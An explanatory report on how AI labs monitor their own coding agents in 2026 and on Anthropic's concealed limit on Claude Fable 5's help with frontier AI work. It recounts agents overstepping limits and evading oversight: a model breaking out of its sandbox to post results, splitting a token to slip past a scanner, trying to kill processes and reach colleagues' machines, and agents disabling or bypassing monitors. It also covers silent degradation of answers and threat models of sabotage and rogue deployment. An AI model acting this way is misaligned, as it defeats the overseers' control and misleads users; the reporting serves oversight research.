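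OpenAI has published results from five months of monitoring its internal coding agents, all before the summer's incidents. Over tens of millions of agent sessions, the monitors raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. That is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, and fewer if the tests are excluded.

OpenAI is the only source for these figures. They are decent evidence that the agents of that period rarely did anything alarming that the monitors could see. A large sample of ordinary work is also more relevant to everyday coding than a hacking test with the safeguards switched off. The figures are much weaker evidence about what the monitors missed. METR and Redwood estimate that 6% to 25% of agent traffic was not eligible for monitoring, but their estimate covers only newer models in July. If the gap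 was similar during the five months, the monitors did not read the equivalent of 600,000 to 2.5 million of every ten million sessions.

The record also covers only the models OpenAI had at the time. A more persistent model can behave differently on the same tasks, as OpenAI found with the model it paused. Something important could also have happened even if the top category is empty. Under OpenAI's October scale, only alerts at the highest severity level go to the security team immediately, so lower-level alerts depend on someone looking at them later.

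OpenAI has since compared models in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result on realistic tasks is encouraging, but OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested limits what its evaluations show. A lower rate per task also doesn't guarantee fewer incidents, because staff who trust a better model may give it more than twice as many tasks.

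### The model that published its own results

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI was allowing limited internal use under monitoring.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It did well at this AI research task, finding a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model.

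The model had instructions to post its results only to Slack. It instead followed the contest's instructions, which tell entrants to submit a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) on GitHub. Its sandbox blocked outside access, but after an hour the model found a vulnerability, got out and opened the pull request. Earlier models had given up on that step.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but several contestants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The method was harmless, but if the model had published a password or a confidential training method, closing the pull request would not have kept it secret.

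In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while the program was running, so that the scanner never detected the whole token. It wrote openly, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it did this to avoid the scanner.

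OpenAI's controls had checked each action separately, blocking forbidden ones and requiring approval for sensitive ones. After these failures, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. OpenAI also wrote new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, because its models had been getting worse at this as a task went on.

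To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines. These ratings may partly reflect luck, because a failed attempt looks less severe than the same attempt when it succeeds.

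When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the model may continue. This avoids losing hours of work to a false alarm, and the user often knows best what the task required. But the user also wants the result, and may not understand a security warning. Even OpenAI's on-call staff, who presumably knew more about security than a typical researcher does, let a hacking evaluation continue after an alert in June.

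OpenAI then restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. But the Hugging Face attack had taken place a week before that report, in evaluations elsewhere in the company that ran without the kind of monitors that supervised employees' agents.

One OpenAI employee, whom thezvi quotes, thought it boded well for safety that the company had taken down a popular system that was speeding up its own work. That is a fair point, because the pause took away a tool researchers wanted. thezvi objects that a company that keeps patching the latest problem is sitting on a time bomb. The patches do fix real failures, and OpenAI found these failures while few people had access. But this approach works only if each new model's first serious failure is small enough to survive, and models with access to training code may not always fail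 as visibly as this one did.

### Keeping the monitors switched on

In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had interfered with a monitor during internal coding work. It also acknowledged several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. The monitors still covered the original agent, but not the workload it had started.

OpenAI updated Auto-Review to detect and block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring, and gave it specific instructions for checking that monitoring is correctly applied. This safeguard is quick to introduce and covers every internal Codex session. However, it depends on one AI system detecting that another's change is dangerous, which can be difficult when the change looks like ordinary cleanup of old code.

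The company's longer-term plan relies less on that judgment. Help Net Security reports that the company wants a monitoring safety case for every category of workload and automatic termination of any workload that falls short. If the system that starts programs blocked any program without a working monitor, an agent that deleted the monitor from a program's code would only prevent that program from running. The code that enforces this requirement would be an obvious candidate for code that agents cannot change, because an agent that could edit it could remove the requirement.

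OpenAI doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation for the behavior. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, the company is testing whether its models tend to avoid being monitored and look for reasons to justify doing so. Clearer instructions and training should help if the models merely fail to understand why a monitor matters, but if they tend to avoid oversight, clearer instructions might only teach them which methods the company is watching for.

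### How Anthropic checks Claude's work

Anthropic puts its most autonomous internal agents in sandboxes or behind classifiers that can block an action. It monitors most other internal use of its frontier agents offline, by reviewing records afterwards. This review happens too late to block an action, but it can reveal patterns that no single session would show, and it doesn't interrupt anyone's work. Anthropic also requires an automated review of changes to infrastructure code before merging.

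Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and its April report on Claude Mythos Preview explain what such checks are meant to prevent. A misaligned model that writes code could deliberately do poor safety research, plant backdoors to help later models, or poison those models' training data. It could also keep itself running inside the company without authorization (a "persistent rogue internal deployment"). Both reports also discuss the review of pull requests, and the April report covers AI-assisted review.

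AI reviewers are fast and don't get tired. Their main weakness is that when Claude reviews Claude's code, the writer and the reviewer may make the same mistake or be fooled by the same argument. A reviewer that sees only the finished code also can't see the reasoning behind it. In Anthropic's sabotage tests, monitors that couldn't read Opus 5.5's reasoning missed about half of its harmful side tasks.

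Anthropic's case for trusting Claude with internal work also depends partly on its assessment of the model's alignment. In February 2026, METR reviewed the company's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version. Its main disagreement was over how well the alignment assessment could detect a problem. The summer's incidents supported that criticism. Anthropic has since added tests for the behavior it missed, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve within its permitted scope.

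Internal models may get less testing than public ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August Risk Report covers a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that had not been through the full set of predeployment tests. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) says Anthropic intended the model for internal use only. Anthropic can argue that the model is only a small step beyond one it had already tested and that no customer would be exposed to it. But internal models write the lab's code, so a flaw in this one's behavior could affect later models before any customer saw it.

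The same Risk Report lists a lapse in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic's October plan to move internal agents onto centralized infrastructure should reduce such lapses, because the company would know which agents are running. But one faulty setting could then weaken the controls on every agent at once.

Anthropic has more specific rules for the code behind its RL environments. In the spring, the company discovered that some training runs had accidentally scored a model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. Several misconfigurations in the software that runs the environments caused the error, and while investigating, Anthropic found other problems in messy code that had accumulated over time. Rewards and environments must now meet an agreed specification, and technical safeguards make accidental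 scoring of the reasoning less likely. Anthropic doesn't attribute the errors to AI-written code, but the specification applies whether a person or a model wrote the code.

### Whether people can keep up

Anthropic's review of training environments had fallen behind by spring 2026. Automated checks flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. More automated checks would have made the queue longer, because reviewers didn't have enough time for the cases already flagged. The backlog was one reason for the April freeze.

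Some lab employees describe a similar change in ordinary coding. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore, according to Bodkin and colleagues. The pseudonymous OpenAI researcher roon wrote that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described stages of AI adoption and placed Anthropic at the third, where people manage "by exception" and step in only when something looks wrong. He said the company was pushing toward the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents itself. These are remarks by individuals, and none measures how much code people at the labs still read.

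A company outside the frontier labs offers much better data. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. They reached that goal after ten months. By then, the firm labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

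The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer began using AI. To account for general trends, they also looked at colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with experience. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain, but people had more code to review, whatever the cause.

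The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If a team's monthly pull requests rose from 100 to 200, the number reviewed by people would have risen from 89 to 136, but the number that no person reviewed would have risen from 11 to 64. The added pull requests were also larger, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment.

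The rates of merges, reverts and fixes after merging nevertheless stayed flat. A revert undoes a change, usually because it caused trouble. The simplest favorable explanation is that automated reviewers and tests caught enough of the errors to make up for the missing human attention. Human review may also never have prevented many reverts, since its other purpose is to keep colleagues informed about the code. Or the additional errors may take longer than the study period to surface.

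The result is weak evidence about frontier labs. When a business application breaks, customers quickly notice and an engineer reverts the change. But a grader that slightly favors cheating can run for weeks without any visible error, so a flat revert rate at a lab would be much less reassuring. Reverting the code also may not repair the damage. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training and changed the environments after seeing signs of cheating.

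Output at the firm doubled, while merged code per engineer at Anthropic rose eightfold. The firm also used released models to build customer-support software, so it had little reason to worry about a model trying to influence its own successor. The labs may have more capable review tools and more skilled staff, which would put them in a better position than the comparison suggests. Still, the study shows that a company can lose much of its human review within a year while its usual measures of quality stay the same.

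Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on how closely people review AI-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than those from people, which suggests that reviewers do engage with AI-written code, although agents' pull requests merged faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the codebase got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

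These findings can both be true, because a few heavily discussed pull requests raise the average number of comments even if most get none. Comments are also a poor measure of human attention when bots write them, and review bots wrote about half of the comments at He and colleagues' firm. Bodkin and colleagues counted only human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects, and found that the rate fell as the volume of code rose. This rate is closer to what a lab needs to know, though a reviewer who leaves no comments may still have read all the code.

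### Testing whether anyone understands the code

Since people can't read every line, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check whether people still understand the work as a whole. An independent auditor picks a contribution, such as a change to a training recipe or a finished experiment. The people responsible for it explain it in a meeting without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

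The team would need to thoroughly understand the design, the process and what the code does, and be familiar with the findings. Each member wouldn't need to know everything, as long as the team together covered every key aspect. Nobody would have to explain the root causes of a model's behavior, because the field can't yet do that. If the team couldn't cover every key aspect, it would have to stop developing the contribution, and any release that depended on it, until it had fixed the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authorization to release and have to roll back the affected releases.

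The main appeal of sampling is that an auditor can detect a general loss of understanding by examining a small share of contributions instead of all the code. Staff who might be audited also have a reason to pay attention. As some evidence for this effect, Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked automated advice more carefully. They also cite randomized trials in which developers who learned a programming library with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. If that happens at the labs, review could get worse even when people have time for it.

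The proposal is untested at a frontier lab, and it measures how well engineers understand the code, which doesn't guarantee that the code is correct. An engineer can explain a grader's design perfectly and still miss one harmful line, especially if a model has hidden it. Chan and colleagues suggest testing for that by having an agent plant faults and counting how many the reviewers catch. A team could catch planted bugs with good software and still have no idea why its latest experiment worked, so the two tests would find different problems.

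Lack of access is less of an obstacle for outside assessors than it was. According to ITPro, OpenAI's November agreements give its assessors access to some source code and monitoring systems and let them talk with the engineers responsible for the work. None of the four assessors is assigned to find out how well those engineers understand the code their models write.

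## Limits on customers who use models to build AI

Anthropic has no known cap on how much of its own code Claude writes, but it limits how much its strongest models help customers build advanced AI. It introduced this limit with Claude Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards. Only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. At first, Anthropic didn't tell users when the limit affected them. A day after the release, it announced that it would make the limit visible but keep it in place.

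### The hidden version

Anthropic disclosed the measure in Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document of test results and safety information. The limit applied to requests for help developing frontier large language models. Anthropic gave three examples: pretraining pipelines, which prepare text and feed it to a model; distributed training infrastructure, which lets many specialized chips train one model together; and the design of those chips.

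When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or suspected distillation (using one model's output to train another), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. For requests about frontier AI development, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively and without a notice. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage, which names three methods Anthropic could use: changing the prompt, adding "steering vectors" (numerical patterns that push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or using a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small number of weights.

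Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It could affect a large share of those organizations' requests. If they sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, Fable 5 would give weakened answers to at least 30% of their requests. They probably send more traffic than average, which would lower the percentage.

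Anthropic did not mention the limit in its launch announcement, though it described the cybersecurity, biology and distillation safeguards and promised to inform users whenever one of them triggered.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main concern was the pace of AI development. It wrote that recent models can accelerate their own development, and it worried about helping other companies build equally risky systems without equally strong safeguards. It said it was uncertain how severe this risk was.

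Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Because the terms mainly restrain customers who intend to follow them, Anthropic wanted a technical barrier that would also slow "the actors most willing to violate these terms."

Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the backlash, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. Hiding the safeguard does help against people trying to evade the rule, but an honest user whose request is flagged by mistake also gets no signal and so can't report the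 error.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 also treats the limit as protection against Claude itself. If another frontier lab used Claude for important research, a misaligned Claude could secretly undermine it. The limit gives such labs less reason to use Fable 5 this way. Anthropic also expects that the lab's staff would probably notice sabotage from the model's visible thinking or from clumsy, inexplicable actions. The hidden safeguard would have made sabotage harder to notice, because a lab that received strangely poor training code from Claude couldn't have told whether the model was misbehaving or Anthropic had weakened it.

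### The objections

Suppose a university group asks Fable 5 to program two ways of dividing a training run among chips, to see which is faster. If the hidden safeguard triggers on only one request, the group gets one good program and one poor one, and may publish the wrong conclusion. A refusal would have delayed the group but not distorted its results. Willison objected to corrupting work silently in this way, and he found Anthropic's concern about self-improving AI rather like science fiction.

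Anthropic's testing suggests the interference could be substantial. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which the company noticed while checking the model for apparent distress. The version it launched didn't increase apparent distress, but that doesn't measure the accuracy of the answers, and Anthropic is not known to have published a measure that does.

The concealment also hurt small research groups more than the rivals it was meant to slow. A large lab can time the code Claude writes and compare it with code from its own model. Students often use Claude because they have nobody to ask, and they are much less likely to notice a weak answer.

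Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is itself misaligned. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to openly restrict the model's use in cybersecurity and biology, even if the filters were frustrating. Because only the AI research limit was hidden, he suspected that it had more to do with protecting Anthropic's lead than with safety. He also argued that researchers outside the leading labs help keep AI safe by spreading an understanding of how it works, and these researchers were among the people most likely to trigger the limit.

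*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports similar complaints from others. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behavior. If he is right, the policy could also make people more suspicious of safety limits unrelated to competition.

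Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the model would limit its help with AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research. He probably overstated how much the limit on AI development affected this work, because training a specialized medical model seldom involves building a frontier language model. The separate biology safeguard was a bigger obstacle. But while the AI development limit was hidden, medical researchers couldn't check whether it had affected an answer.

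In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi defended the limit but not its concealment, arguing that Anthropic can legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models even if its motive is partly competitive. This reasonably defends a refusal, because companies don't normally have to help their competitors, but it doesn't justify selling customers a worse answer than they have reason to expect.

### The reversal

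Anthropic apologized on 10 June, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It revised the system card the next day and began making the safeguard visible that week.

| | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Frontier language model development | The same |
| Response in Claude's apps | A weakened answer from Fable 5 | An answer from an Opus model |
| Notice to the user | None | Every time |
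| Response to developers' programs | A weakened answer | A refusal with a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback |
| Expected mistakes | Very few false positives | More false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers |

Lambert had asked in his original post why Anthropic didn't simply use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, and Anthropic then adopted roughly that approach. He praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore the trust Anthropic had broken. Willison welcomed the visibility and wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

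The new version is somewhat less precise but more honest. A user who is wrongly blocked can now reword the request, switch to another company's model or report the mistake. Someone trying to evade the limit also learns that their request was blocked, which Anthropic had wanted to avoid.

After the reversal, Anthropic put more emphasis on national security. It told Fortune that the United States and its allies have an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that it didn't want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for example by optimizing their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). This argument supports the restriction on chip design well, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse help with training infrastructure to a university in an allied country.

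### The limit in later Claude models

Anthropic has kept the limit in later models, including Fable 5.1, released in September. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives examples of what the limit covers: distributed training infrastructure, chip design, and kernels for certain non-standard chips. A kernel here is a small program that performs calculations on a chip, not the operating-system kernel that a sandbox has to protect. The list omits pretraining pipelines, one of the original examples, but it isn't exhaustive.

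The limit has also been extended to a cheaper line of models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers, and flagged requests go to Opus 5, which has no such limit. Anthropic ran Opus 5.5's published benchmarks with its safeguards on, so Opus 5 completed the frontier AI development tasks that they flagged, which probably lowered the scores.

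These notices are clearer than what Anthropic tells people before they choose a model. The opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 names biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted fields but doesn't mention AI development.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the user's question is harmless. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger this category. Customers still pay for these refusals. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request containing 100,000 tokens would cost $1, and an answer from the fallback model would cost extra.

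Anthropic charges for these blocks to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and says it measured few false positives in this category as of September. Even so, many of the flagged users could have been blocked by mistake. If the classifier flagged 0.03% of traffic and half of those flags were wrong, mistaken blocks would make up only 0.015% of traffic. The share of flagged requests that were harmless would be more useful to researchers.

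### Contracts and other labs

Anthropic told Fortune that terms against building competing models are standard across the industry. Anthropic had an interest in presenting its own terms as normal, but companies publish their terms of service, so customers can check the claim. No comparable technical limit is publicly known at OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI.

The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that those companies have no such limit. Anthropic left its own out of the launch post, and a company that said nothing could weaken answers in the same way for a long time before anyone noticed. An outsider could test for this by comparing the quality of a model's answers on frontier training tasks with its answers on equally difficult tasks in unrelated subjects. A gap could raise suspicion but wouldn't prove intent, because the model might simply be worse at one subject.

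A contract and a classifier also restrict different things. Anthropic's contract prohibits developing a competing model, so whether it applies depends on the customer's purpose. The classifier evaluates only the content of the conversation, and a university's training code can look just like a rival's. A competitor that hides its purpose can therefore break the contract undetected, and the classifier can block a researcher who complies with it.

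### One rule for customers, another for the lab

Anthropic used Mythos 5 for its own research while limiting customers' use of it. Its staff had worked with the model extensively before its release, and Claude already wrote most of the company's merged code.

Anthropic's test of how much its models can speed up small-scale training code gives a rough idea of what a flagged customer loses. In a corrected version run in June, Mythos 5 made the code about 70 times as fast on average, compared with 33 times for Opus 4.8, the model that answered flagged requests at the time. Opus 4.8 often stopped after one round of improvements, so its average probably understates what it could do if prompted to continue.

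The best justification for treating customers differently is that Anthropic can supervise its own staff and agents much more closely than another company's. It can read their records, stop their work and decide how to use the resulting model. It has no control over the safeguards on a powerful system that a customer has built with Claude. If AI-assisted research is dangerous, there is a case for confining it to fewer places. A company can also use a risky tool it developed responsibly without selling it to everyone.

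The strongest criticism is that the rule leaves the leading lab free to accelerate. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was allowing itself to advance the frontier with its best model while holding everyone else back, which would also concentrate power. He proposed instead that the lab with the top model should not use it for frontier research, but that everyone else should have access to it. He argued that the frontier, by definition, wouldn't advance under this rule.

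That last step doesn't quite follow, because a lab in second place could use the top model to overtake the leader, which would advance the frontier. The new leader would then have to stop, but the labs could keep overtaking each other. The proposal would also require them to agree on which model was best. Even so, Howard identified a real mismatch between Anthropic's concern and its remedy. If the danger is that AI research moves too fast, the leader's own research is an obvious part of the problem. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI.

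The limit also does little to slow Anthropic's largest rivals, because OpenAI and Google can use their own frontier models. It matters more to startups, universities and developers of open models, which depend on buying access. Some of them may become competitors, but few can speed up frontier AI development as much as Anthropic can. Anthropic had also confidentially filed for a stock market listing shortly before the release, so it had a financial reason to protect its lead, whatever its safety concerns.

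The limit is easier to justify as a way to keep dangerous capabilities under supervision than as a way to slow AI development overall. But the need for supervision would also justify giving access to outsiders with good safeguards, as Anthropic already does in other fields. Verified life-science organizations can apply for fuller access to its most capable models, and defensive cybersecurity teams can apply for fewer restrictions on some models. The help page for these programs lists no equivalent for AI researchers. An application process that assessed a group's safeguards and monitoring would fit Anthropic's stated concern more closely, though Anthropic would still decide which potential competitors to approve.
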